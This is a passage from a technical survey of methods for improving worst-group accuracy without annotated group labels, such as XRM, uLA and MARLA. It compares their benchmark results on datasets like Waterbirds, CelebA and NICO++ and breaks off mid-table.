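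$$\Big(p_i - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\cdot\frac{K}{K-1}$$

With two classes this equals $2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for an undecided twin and 0.8 for one that is 90% confident. The label stays the same if $\hat y_i$ already matches it. Moderate confidence is enough to change a label because the draw is repeated at each step. A twin that stays 60% confident in the wrong class has a 20% chance of changing the label at each step, and an 89% chance of changing it at least once in ten steps.

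Suppose twin A trains on an image of a waterbird on land, and twin B, which has never trained on this image, is 90% confident that it shows a landbird. XRM will probably relabel the image as a landbird. Twin A's half then contains one fewer exception to the rule that birds on land are landbirds, so A relies more on the background and makes more confident mistakes on B's half. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. In the ideal case, the labels eventually describe the background instead of the bird.

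The twins have their own hyperparameters. XRM chooses the pair with the most labels that differ from the originals at the end of training, because each changed label should mark a confident held-out mistake. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that the number of changed labels correlated strongly with the final model's worst-group accuracy. Almost all the changed labels belonged to the two smallest groups, and their number levelled off as training converged.

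The last step returns to the original labels. XRM puts an example $(x, y)$ in the minority environment if either twin gets it wrong:

$$e(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f^a(x) \neq y \text{ or } f^b(x) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule works on both training and validation examples because at least one twin has never trained on any given example. Each combination of one of the two environments and a class is then a group for Group DRO, which a developer can tune by its worst-group accuracy on the inferred validation groups.

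Pezeshki and colleagues found that XRM needs both the held-out predictions and the label changes. XRM took 10 minutes to run on Waterbirds, compared with 20 hours for Learning to Split, an earlier method that searches for the most revealing division of the data.

Pezeshki and colleagues criticize earlier methods for needing a precise limit on the first model's capacity, but their own image experiments also limit capacity by freezing the pretrained network during XRM, though this limit needs no tuning. XRM also probably misidentifies mislabeled examples as minority examples, as JTT does. CrossSplit, a method for data with wrong labels, uses much the same kind of held-out mistake as a sign that a label is wrong.

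### How far the parity extends

Pezeshki and colleagues trained three methods on both kinds of groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Annotated | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| Group DRO | XRM | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 80.4 |
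| RWG | Annotated | 87.3 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 73.4 | 78.7 |
| RWG | XRM | 82.0 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| SUBG | Annotated | 87.1 | 83.9 | 52.4 | 71.1 | 73.6 |
| SUBG | XRM | 77.7 | 81.1 | 72.0 | 44.6 | 68.9 |

XRM's groups give about the same accuracy as the annotated groups only with Group DRO, where they are slightly better on the image datasets and slightly worse on the text datasets. With RWG, XRM's groups are worse on all four datasets, by 2.3 points on average. XRM therefore did not recover the annotated groups exactly, since identical groups would give about the same accuracy with every training method.

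With SUBG, XRM's groups score 4.8 points lower on average than annotated groups, and this understates the gap. With annotated groups, the MultiNLI score of 52.4% has a standard deviation of 25.8 points, so some of those runs probably failed. Without MultiNLI, SUBG averages 80.7% with annotated groups and 67.8% with XRM's. On CivilComments, subsampling XRM's groups gave 44.6%, far worse than the 65.4% from subsampling the classes alone.

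Group DRO may be less affected by poorly inferred groups than RWG and SUBG, because it reduces the weight of any group whose loss is already low. RWG and SUBG give every inferred group equal weight, however small or mixed it is, and a single tiny group can make SUBG discard most of the training data.

The parity also depends on the Group DRO scores with annotated groups, which are lower here than elsewhere on two datasets. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI, which are 3.3 and 5.6 points above XRM. On CivilComments, ERM with group labels for model selection scored 74.0%, slightly more than Group DRO with either annotated or inferred groups, so the results on that dataset are weak evidence about the quality of the groups in these experiments.

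Over all seven datasets in the paper, Group DRO averages 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human-annotated ones. The entire lead comes from ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. Colour agrees with the class in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test time. The human annotations record which of the two environments an image came from. Colour predicts the class well in both, so Group DRO still uses it and scores 10.1%, about what a classifier would get from colour alone. XRM separates the images whose colour fits the class from those whose colour doesn't. With these groups, Group DRO reaches 69.7%.

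XRM found more useful environments than the supplied ones, but a comparison with annotations of the attribute itself would have been fairer. With ColorMNIST excluded, worst-group accuracy is 80.1% with annotated groups and 79.5% with XRM's inferred groups.

XRM's lead over other label-free methods is also smaller than Pezeshki and colleagues describe. They name JTT, which averages 58.9%, as the runner-up among methods without any group labels, which would put XRM 21.5 points ahead. But their results also include BAM, a 2023 method that amplifies a first model's bias by giving each training example an adjustable term in the loss. BAM averages 79.8%, 0.6 points behind XRM. It beats XRM on Waterbirds and CivilComments but trails it on CelebA and MultiNLI.

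The inferred groups are also useful for model selection alone. Pezeshki and colleagues trained models with ERM and selected among them using XRM's validation groups. Worst-group accuracy averaged 60.1% over the seven datasets, compared with 58.3% when selecting by worst-class accuracy and 60.8% when selecting with annotated groups. On CelebA, selecting with XRM's groups gave better models than selecting with annotated ones (58.6% compared with 55.1%). On CivilComments it gave worse models than selecting by worst-class accuracy (64.7% compared with 67.2%), and the result varied widely between runs.

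### When the easy feature is the right one

Like JTT, XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the misleading one. Pezeshki and colleagues used four versions of ColorMNIST to test what happens when this assumption is false. In each version, either shape or colour is the stable feature, meaning it predicts the class equally well in training and at test time. The other feature agrees with the class in only 10% of test images. The table gives test accuracy in percent, where "best possible" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the stable feature.

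| Shape agrees with class in training | Colour agrees with class in training | Stable feature | ERM | XRM with Group DRO | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | Shape | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| 75% | 85% | Colour | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| 85% | 75% | Shape | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| 85% | 75% | Colour | 75 | 40 | 75 |

Once the training environments are pooled, the top two versions look the same, and so do the bottom two. XRM scores 34 and 15 points higher than ERM on the versions where shape is stable, and 28 and 35 points lower where colour is stable. Averaged over the four versions, ERM scores 66% and XRM 62.5%, so a developer who doesn't know which feature to trust would gain nothing from XRM here.

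On the standard benchmarks, the designers have already judged the easy feature misleading, since they want a classifier to ignore background, gender and negation words. A developer with a new dataset would have to make that judgement without a test set with group labels to confirm it.

### A linear probe as a stand-in for the attribute

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, propose unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). It gets its stand-in for the attribute from self-supervised learning, which trains a network on images without class labels, for example by teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture.

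They freeze this network and train a linear classifier, or *probe*, on its features to predict the class. A linear classifier has too little capacity to memorize the exceptions, so it tends to rely on whatever attribute is easiest to use. They then use its prediction $\hat y_{\text{bias}}$ in place of the missing attribute label. On Waterbirds, if the probe predicted "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background, its predictions would identify the background of every image.

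The next step estimates from the training data how often each class $y$ occurs with each probe prediction. The final network starts from the self-supervised one and learns the class with an adjusted output:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y \mid \hat y_{\text{bias}}(x))\big)$$

Here $h_\theta(x)_y$ is the network's raw score (logit) for class $y$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0$ the method reduces to ERM. At test time, predictions use the raw scores without the adjustment.

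Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land, so with a perfect probe and $\eta = 1$ the added term favours "landbird" by $\ln(3498/56) \approx 4.1$ for every image on land. On water it favours "waterbird" by about 1.7. The network no longer has to learn the link between background and bird, because the added term already supplies it. To classify a waterbird on land correctly during training, the network must extract enough evidence from the bird itself to outweigh the 4.1 in favour of "landbird".

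Tsirigotis and colleagues use the same probe for model selection. They divide the validation set by true class and probe prediction, measure accuracy in each part, and choose the model with the highest minimum or average accuracy across the parts. With two classes, this splits each class into examples the probe gets right and examples it gets wrong, the same form as XRM's groups. Unlike worst-class accuracy, this score can reveal errors concentrated in one part of a class, provided the probe has learned the relevant attribute.

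They tested the score on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, in which the type of image corruption was correlated with the class. Across a hyperparameter search, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with test accuracy averaged equally over the groups. The correlation fell to 0.69 when the stand-in came from a network trained with class labels throughout. Such a network can fit its training set completely, and then its predictions no longer separate the groups and the score becomes ordinary accuracy.

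uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, where the standard deviation over five runs was 3.7 points. Logit correction (LC), a related method that trains its biased network alongside the final one and uses group labels for model selection, reached 90.5% and 88.1%. The differences of 4.4 and 1.6 points roughly estimate how much accuracy uLA loses by not using group labels for model selection, since the two methods also differ in other ways.

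### Label-free methods since 2025

Recent methods mostly adapt the last layer of a trained network instead of retraining all of it. Evidential Alignment, from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, estimates how uncertain a model is about each example. The last layer produces an amount of evidence $e_k \geq 0$ for each of the $K$ classes, and the uncertainty is

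$$u(x) = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (e_k(x) + 1)}$$

The value $u(x)$ is 1 when there is no evidence for any class and falls as evidence accumulates. The method then refits the last layer on class-balanced samples, weighting correctly classified examples by 1 and misclassified ones by $u(x)$.

Ye and colleagues describe this as upweighting the mistakes, but $u(x)$ can't exceed 1, so under the published formula a mistake never counts for more than a correct answer. A mistake with evidence of 0 and 8 for two classes counts for only 0.2. If the code follows the formula, the weighting that improves JTT therefore can't explain this method's gains.

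The improvement may also come from the data used for refitting. Ye and colleagues refit on half of the validation set, using only its class labels, and select models on the other half by worst-class accuracy. Half of the Waterbirds validation set contains about 66 waterbirds on land, more than the 56 in the entire training set. Evidential Alignment scored 92.2% on Waterbirds, but Yang and colleagues had already reached 89.0% with a class-balanced refit on validation data without group labels. The improvement on CelebA is harder to explain this way, since Evidential Alignment reached 84.4% and the class-balanced refit 73.7%.

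*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* reports much lower scores for Evidential Alignment in its own tests without group labels: 78.9% on Waterbirds, 65.7% on CelebA and 65.6% on MultiNLI, where Ye and colleagues had reported 74.5%. The two papers divide the data differently, which may explain the gap. The later paper sets aside part of the training set for adapting models, and if Evidential Alignment also had to use that part, it lost the benefit of the better-balanced validation images.

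The same paper proposes MARLA (misclassification-aware rank-limited adaptation). It trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training set, then uses it to weight each example in the held-out 20% in proportion to $\exp(\gamma(1 - p_y))$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour mistakes. MARLA then finds the $k$ directions along which the weighted examples vary most in the network's features, and learns a correction to the class scores that uses only those directions.

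Restricting the correction seems to help. On Waterbirds, MARLA scored 90.1%, while refitting the entire last layer scored 82.0%. On CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset, the scores were 75.3% and 56.4%. The Waterbirds result is surprisingly high, given that 20% of the training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. Hill and colleagues saw no gain over ERM from refitting on such data without class balancing, though MARLA's weights change the effective proportions.

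*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's last layer with several classifiers. Each classifier compares an image with typical examples (prototypes) of each class, and training encourages the classifiers to rely on different features and examples. The aim is for at least some of them to work for groups that nobody has identified.

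The next table compares these methods with others that use some validation labels. "Gap" is the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO with annotated groups minus that of the method, so a negative gap means the method did better. Gaps for ResNet-50 networks are relative to the 91.4% and 88.9% reported by Sagawa and colleagues. Gaps for Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), the method of Zhu and colleagues, are relative to Group DRO on the same CLIP networks.

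| Method | Network | Human group labels | Waterbirds | Gap | CelebA | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM (2023) | ResNet-50 | None | 89.1% | 2.3 | 80.1% | 8.8 |
| uLA (2023) | ResNet-50 | None | 86.1% | 5.3 | 86.5% | 2.4 |
| XRM with Group DRO (2024) | ResNet-50 | None | 88.1% | 3.3 | 89.1% | −0.2 |
| Prototypical ensembles (2025) | ResNet-50 | None | 91.0% | 0.4 | 81.9% | 7.0 |
| Evidential Alignment (2025) | ResNet-50 | None | 92.2% | −0.8 | 84.4% | 4.5 |
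| MARLA (2026) | ResNet-50 | None | 90.1% | 1.3 | 82.8% | 6.1 |
| PPA (2025) | CLIP ResNet-50 | Validation, for selection | 84.3% | −9.2 | 91.1% | −7.0 |
| PPA (2025) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Validation, for selection | 87.2% | 3.6 | 90.4% | −2.1 |
| ProME (2026) | ResNet-50 | Validation, for refitting and selection | 93.1% | −1.7 | 89.3% | −0.4 |

None of the six methods without human group labels closes the gap in worst-group accuracy to Group DRO on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The prototypical ensembles, Evidential Alignment and MARLA come within 1.3 points of Group DRO or pass it on Waterbirds, but fall 4.5 to 7.0 points short on CelebA. XRM comes close to or passes Group DRO on CelebA but falls short on Waterbirds.

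Model selection probably explains part of this pattern. These three methods select by worst-class accuracy, and BAM uses a similar criterion based on differences between the classes. Such criteria work well on the balanced Waterbirds validation set but can't separate blond men from blond women on CelebA. XRM and uLA select by inferred groups and do better there. Selecting with annotated validation groups raised MARLA's CelebA score from 82.8% to 85.0%, so selection accounts for at most about a third of its gap.

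The gap remains clearest on MultiNLI. Without group labels, the prototypical ensembles reach 69.3%, MARLA 69.7%, BAM 70.8%, XRM 72.1% and Evidential Alignment 74.5%, while Sagawa and colleagues reached 77.7% with Group DRO. CivilComments scores are too inconsistent to compare. DFR scores 81.8% in Ye and colleagues' results and 70.1% in Wang and colleagues', which suggests the two teams used different versions of the groups.

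Another risk is that a method that helps on Waterbirds can evidently do a lot of harm on other data, such as medical records. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* tested methods without group labels on GRACE, an acute coronary syndrome registry, where ERM already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. MARLA reached 94.2%, which is within the noise, but JTT fell to 67.2% and AFR to 52.7%. On MIMIC-IV, which contains intensive-care records, MARLA improved on ERM by 6.1 points, while Evidential Alignment was 14.5 points worse. A developer without group labels would not see such a drop in worst-group accuracy.

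### Separating the groups from the pretraining

A new method often comes with a new pretrained network, which makes it hard to tell whether better groups or better features raised its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues provide the most useful controlled comparison, varying the loss and the source of the groups while keeping the features fixed. Their method, PPA, trains a linear classifier on frozen CLIP features to predict the inferred group instead of the class. During training, it adds the logarithm of each group's share of the data to that group's score, much as uLA does for classes. It then sums the weights of the groups within each class to obtain an ordinary classifier.

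| Training on CLIP ResNet-50 features | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| PPA's loss, groups inferred without removing class-name directions | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| PPA's loss, groups inferred after removing them | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PPA's loss, annotated groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

When Zhu and colleagues replaced annotated groups with inferred ones, keeping the features and the loss unchanged, worst-group accuracy fell by 2.5 points on Waterbirds, 0.4 on CelebA and 0.5 on MetaShift. The quality of the inferred groups mattered most on CelebA, where the better groups raised accuracy by 21.1 points. However, they selected models using annotated validation groups, so these figures measure only the effect of inferring the training groups.

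The comparison also explains PPA's large negative gaps. On these features, Group DRO with annotated groups scored 75.1% on Waterbirds, 9.2 points below PPA with inferred groups. PPA scored even higher with annotated groups, so its lead over Group DRO comes from its loss function rather than from the inferred groups.

Changing the network alone has a large effect on worst-group accuracy. The table gives results for two CLIP networks, a ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-L/14.

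| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.9% | 65.9% | 11.9% | 28.3% |
| JTT | 61.7% | 83.6% | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| PPA | 84.3% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO | 75.1% | 90.8% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, JTT improved by 21.9 points with the larger network, more than the 13.4-point gap between JTT and Group DRO on the smaller one. PPA's gain over ERM was 76.4 points with the ResNet-50 and 21.3 with the ViT-L/14, so the benefit of a method depends heavily on the features it starts with. Correction was still needed with better features, since ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 28.3%. The networks differ in architecture and size, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of pretraining.

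On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with 1% of training examples going against the correlation, uLA scored 62.5% averaged equally over groups, and Group DRO with annotated groups scored 38.3%. This comparison needs similar care, because uLA started from a self-supervised network and Tsirigotis and colleagues copied the Group DRO score from an earlier paper. Changing only the self-supervised method varied uLA's score from 50.1% to 62.5%.

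On these images and on CelebA, fine-tuning the pretrained network with the ordinary loss gave little improvement over training from scratch. The large gains appeared only with the logit adjustment, and using true attribute labels instead of the probe made little further difference. On a task where some combinations of attribute and class were missing from training, however, pretraining explains uLA's advantage.

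The environments that ProME infers seem to contribute almost nothing to its final accuracy. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty that makes training use these environments, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 5.9 points lower before they refitted the last layer on labelled validation data, but 0.4 points higher afterwards.

Results for XRM give some evidence that inferred groups can work without large pretrained networks. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on Dominoes, images with a handwritten digit above a picture of clothing or a vehicle. The digit agreed with the class in 99% of training images and half of test images. With clothing, Group DRO scored 86.7% using XRM's groups and 85.3% using the true groups. With vehicles, it scored 68.8% and 69.4%. ERM scored about 50% on both datasets. These datasets suit XRM unusually well, since the digit is easy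 to learn and the lower picture always predicts the class.

### Groups from vision-language models

A model such as CLIP can also supply groups directly. One method, contrastive adapters (CA), marks an image as a minority example if CLIP, with no training on the dataset, misclassifies it. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on Waterbirds, this found 46.4% of the worst group, and only 15.6% of the marked images belonged to that group. JTT had higher recall and precision with the same network. CA's low recall is roughly as expected, because this CLIP network classifies 54.2% of the worst group correctly without training, and CA doesn't mark those images.

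CA reached worst-group accuracies of 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, close to PPA's 84.3% and 91.1%. It trains a small additional network to bring images of the same class closer together, which apparently doesn't require accurate groups. Both methods used annotated validation groups for model selection in this comparison.

A developer who knows the attribute can instead name it in the prompt, for example by asking CLIP to match an image to "a photo of a waterbird on land". This takes little effort but is unreliable. With ViT-L/14, Zhu and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 27.0% to 66.9% but lowered it on Waterbirds from 26.5% to 25.4%. With ResNet-50, it lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

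Other methods correct the model at test time, without inferring groups or training anything. *SegDebias* (2025) applies image segmentation to CLIP and reports the highest worst-group accuracy among the debiasing methods it compares on Waterbirds and CelebA. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) breaks the features of vision-language models into simpler components and classifies with the component for the object. This raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets, most for MERU and HyCoCLIP, which place features in hyperbolic space.

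Both papers measure improvement over a vision-language model used without further training, which is a low baseline. In Zhu and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-L/14, this baseline has a worst-group accuracy of 26.5% on Waterbirds and 27.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.8% and 88.3% for Group DRO on the same network's features. A method can therefore improve greatly on the baseline and still leave most of the gap to Group DRO.

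## Groups that never appear in training

Most of the methods above need at least a few training examples of a rare group to upweight, such as the 56 images of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. In attribute generalization, the test data contain attribute values, or combinations of attribute and class, that never appear in training. No weighting scheme can upweight missing examples, so annotated groups lose most of their advantage over inferred ones.

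### Why weights cannot replace a missing group

Reweighting estimates the loss on the test data from the training data. If $\alpha_g$ and $\beta_g$ are the shares of group $g$ in training and test data, and $L_g$ is its average loss, then

$$\sum_g \beta_g L_g = \sum_g \alpha_g \, \frac{\beta_g}{\alpha_g} \, L_g$$

so each training example from group $g$ needs the weight $\beta_g/\alpha_g$. For the four Waterbirds groups to count equally, a waterbird on land needs a weight of about 21. If training had only one such image, the weight would be about 1,200. With none, the formula divides by zero, and there is no image to carry the weight. Tsirigotis and colleagues make this point in terms of importance sampling, which requires every group in the test data to have a nonzero probability in training.

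Group DRO has the same problem because it takes the maximum loss over only the groups that have training examples, which leaves out the missing group. SUBG would have to cut every group to zero examples or ignore the missing one. Even perfect group labels on the existing images would not solve this problem.

In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the usual Waterbirds dataset with Waterbirds-100%, whose training set has every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

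| Method | Group labels in training or refitting | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 64.9 ± 1.5 | 46.4 ± 6.9 |
| JTT | No | 86.4 ± 1.0 | 61.3 ± 5.5 |
| CnC | No | 86.5 ± 5.9 | 62.1 ± 0.9 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.2 ± 1.3 | 56.5 ± 1.4 |
| DFR | Yes | 89.7 ± 2.4 | 48.2 ± 0.4 |

Group DRO and DFR lead on the usual Waterbirds dataset but fall behind JTT and CnC on Waterbirds-100%. In Waterbirds-100%, the annotated groups are the same as the classes, so the group labels add no information beyond the class labels. Group DRO's remaining lead over ERM probably comes from treating the two classes more equally.

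The same paper notes that the training images and labels would be identical if the task were to classify backgrounds instead of birds. As with the coloured digits, the training set doesn't show which feature matters, so a method that classifies the birds correctly must use information from elsewhere.

### New values and new combinations

If the training set contains waterbirds and land backgrounds but no waterbirds on land, only the combination is new. If test photographs show birds in snow and no training photograph does, the attribute value itself is new. Attribute labels can help with a new combination, though not by reweighting the training examples.

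Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that class $y$ and attribute $a$ each contribute a separate term to how likely an image $x$ is:

$$p(x \mid y, a) \propto \exp\big(-E_1(x, y) - E_2(x, a)\big)$$

Writing $E(y, a)$ for the sum of the two terms, the missing group then follows from the other three:

$$E(\text{waterbird, land}) = E(\text{landbird, land}) - E(\text{landbird, water}) + E(\text{waterbird, water})$$

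Their method trains a classifier to predict the bird and the background together. It then adjusts the scores to the group proportions expected at test time, including the missing group's. They prove that this works for every combination that such a sum can produce when its coefficients add up to one, and that no method can handle more combinations under the same assumptions.

The guarantee doesn't cover Waterbirds-100%, because no such sum of its two remaining groups gives a waterbird on land. It also doesn't cover snow, because training provides no term for it. And it requires the images within each group to look the same at test time as in training. Within these limits, however, labels are useful in a way that experiments with Group DRO can't show.

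### Living17, NICO++ and ImageNetBG

SubpopBench, a 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, includes three datasets with attributes withheld from training. Two of them are Living17 and ImageNetBG. Living17 has 17 classes of living things, each divided into subclasses. Networks train on some subclasses and are tested on others, as if they had learned "bear" from two species and were then shown a third. ImageNetBG has nine classes of objects. Networks train on photographs with their original backgrounds and are tested on objects with new backgrounds. Neither Living17 nor ImageNetBG has attribute labels, so worst-group accuracy on each is the accuracy on its worst class.

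NICO++ has 60 classes in six contexts: autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water. Yang and colleagues removed from training every combination of class and context with fewer than 75 images. The removed groups are new combinations of a familiar class and a familiar context, whereas Living17 and ImageNetBG come closer to testing values that never appear in training.

The table shows worst-group accuracy when neither training nor validation uses attribute labels. Group DRO and DFR therefore use the classes as groups. CRT refits the last layer on class-balanced samples, and ReWeightCRT refits it using weights to balance the classes instead.

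| Method | Living17 | NICO++ | ImageNetBG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 35.0 ± 4.1 | 76.8 ± 0.9 | 46.5 |
| JTT | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 30.6 ± 2.3 | 77.0 ± 0.4 | 45.3 |
| Group DRO | 31.1 ± 1.0 | 31.1 ± 0.9 | 76.4 ± 0.2 | 46.2 |
| DFR | 26.3 ± 0.4 | 38.0 ± 3.8 | 74.4 ± 1.8 | 46.2 |
| CRT | 31.1 ± 0.1 | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 78.2 ± 0.5 | 47.5 |
| ReWeightCRT | 33.1 ± 0.1 | 33.3 ± 0.0 | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 48.0 |

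Yang and colleagues tested 16 alternatives to ERM, including the five in the table. A different one does best on each dataset, beating ERM by 5.4, 3.0 and 1.4 points, and none beats it on all three. The gain on Living17 can't come from weights, because its classes are equally common, which makes all the weights the same. Plain class reweighting scores exactly the same as ERM on Living17 and ImageNetBG.

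The NICO++ scores are also very noisy. Most groups have 50 test images, so their accuracy can only be a multiple of 2%, yet several methods score exactly 33.3% or 25.0% in every run. The worst group is evidently one of the rare combinations with fewer test images, where a few images can change the score by several points.

NICO++ is the only one of the three that can be tested with attribute labels. With labels in both training and validation, Group DRO reached 37.8% and ERM 37.6%. CRT did best, at 43.3%, but Mixup, which blends pairs of images and ignores groups in training, reached 42.7%. DFR fell to 23.7%, for no obvious reason. ERM uses labels only for model selection, so its 2.6-point gain from them may arise because the NICO++ validation data does include the withheld combinations.

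On ImageNetBG, Pezeshki and colleagues found almost no difference between training methods or between sources of groups. They ran ERM, Group DRO, RWG and SUBG, each with classes, human annotations and XRM's environments as groups, and all twelve scores were between 77.2% and 79.5%.

The pretraining data made more difference. On NICO++, Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy almost always rose when they replaced a network pretrained on 1.2 million images with one pretrained on 14 million, and rose again when they used one pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. Collections that large probably contain many of the withheld combinations, so the network may have already seen groups that are missing from the training set. The Living17 networks were not pretrained, which may partly explain their low scores.

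### Familiar shapes in unfamiliar colours

Tsirigotis and colleagues designed a cleaner test of new combinations, sMPI3D, from photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The task is to recognize the object's shape. The objects come in six shapes and six colours, but in training each shape appears in only $C$ of the colours. All shapes and colours are equally common in training. The 54,000 test images are spread evenly over all 36 combinations. The combinations missing from the training data are also missing from the validation data, so colour labels don't help with model selection.

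The table gives accuracy averaged equally over the 36 combinations, with standard deviations over five splits.

| Method | Colour labels | $C=2$ | $C=3$ | $C=4$ | $C=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test combinations seen in training | | 33.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| ERM | No | 31.9 ± 1.7 | 47.7 ± 4.1 | 71.9 ± 7.7 | 83.1 ± 8.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 31.2 ± 1.9 | 46.0 ± 4.1 | 69.7 ± 7.8 | 82.2 ± 8.4 |
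| JTT | No | 31.9 ± 0.9 | 48.9 ± 2.0 | 67.8 ± 3.1 | 83.3 ± 3.5 |
| LC | No | 31.3 ± 1.0 | 45.0 ± 2.3 | 61.7 ± 5.1 | 94.6 ± 0.9 |
| uLA | No | 59.6 ± 3.1 | 80.5 ± 3.2 | 91.1 ± 3.5 | 98.1 ± 0.6 |

ERM, Group DRO and JTT all score close to the share of combinations that appear in training. Presumably they classify those combinations almost perfectly and get nearly all the others wrong, which is worse than guessing among six shapes. This makes sense because if training contains no red cubes, for example, red is reliable evidence that an object is not a cube. uLA does much better. With $C = 3$, it must classify at least 61% of the unseen combinations correctly, since a perfect score on the seen ones would account for only 50 of its 80.5 points.

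This improvement does not come from inferring the colour. uLA uses a linear probe's predictions as a stand-in for the attribute. With $C = 3$, each colour occurs with three shapes, so a probe that relied on colour alone would predict the right shape a third of the time. A linear classifier on the same self-supervised features was right 98.2% of the time on combinations seen in training, so it evidently recognized the shape.

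In the ablation, replacing the probe's predictions with true attribute labels made a large difference on sMPI3D, but not on CelebA or the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Tsirigotis and colleagues conclude that the probe had not recovered the colour and that uLA's lead over the other methods is due to self-supervised pretraining. The linear classifier's result supports the conclusion about pretraining, since it scored 66.1% on the balanced test set without any correction, 18 points more than ERM. Unlike the Instagram photographs, the pretraining images came only from the training set, so they included none of the missing combinations.

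True colour labels may still be useful here, although Group DRO had them and gained nothing. For a red object, logit adjustment could use them to exclude every shape that never appears in red during training, so the network would not have to learn that red rules out a cube. If the additive assumption of Mahajan and colleagues holds, colour labels are sufficient in principle for $C = 4$ and $C = 5$, because in those cases the seen combinations connect every shape with every colour.

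### Whole domains held out

Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM's environments on DomainBed, a suite of datasets in which a domain is missing from training. For example, a network might train on photographs and paintings, then be tested on sketches. They trained with CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of a network's features match across environments. CORAL doesn't depend on weights, so labels could still help despite the division by zero.

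| Dataset | Average: ERM | Average: CORAL, human | Average: CORAL, XRM | Worst domain: ERM | Worst domain: CORAL, human | Worst domain: CORAL, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 78.0 | 77.9 | 77.7 | 64.9 | 65.0 | 66.2 |
| PACS | 83.4 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 77.3 |
| OfficeHome | 65.5 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 52.3 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| TerraInc | 47.0 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 34.6 | 37.2 | 38.0 |
| DomainNet | 31.7 | 42.0 | 35.9 | 9.3 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
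| Mean of the five | 61.1 | 64.2 | 62.8 | 46.7 | 49.3 | 49.4 |

Inferred and human environments give practically equal accuracy on the worst domain. Average accuracy is 1.4 points lower with inferred environments, almost entirely because of DomainNet. There it is 6.1 points lower, and the inferred environments close only 41% of the gap between ERM and the human annotations. One possible reason is that DomainNet has six visual styles, while XRM always divides the data into two environments.

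Pezeshki and colleagues call the two sets of results comparable, which is fair for the other four datasets. But human annotations improve average accuracy on those four by only 1.3 points over ERM, so there was little gain for XRM to match. The annotations clearly raise average accuracy only on DomainNet, where the inferred environments recover less than half of the gain.

### Recent methods for unseen groups

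Newer methods handle unseen groups better, mainly by using information from outside the training set. In SupER, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, a developer must name the broader category that all the classes belong to, such as "bird" or "dog". CLIP then locates the part of each image that matches this word. SupER learns one set of features for that part and another for the rest of the image, and classifies new images with the first set only. It uses no group labels in training.

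On Waterbirds-100%, SupER reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, 17.6 points above CnC. A network trained and tested on images with the backgrounds removed scored 83.0%, so SupER came close to what a classifier can achieve by ignoring the background.

They also used four versions of MetaShift, the cat and dog photographs, in which the test groups are absent from training. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the group counts for one such split. Its training images show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, and every test image shows a shelf. In the results below, a larger $d$ means a greater distance between training and test data.

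| Distance $d$ | ERM | JTT | SupER |
|---|---|---|---|
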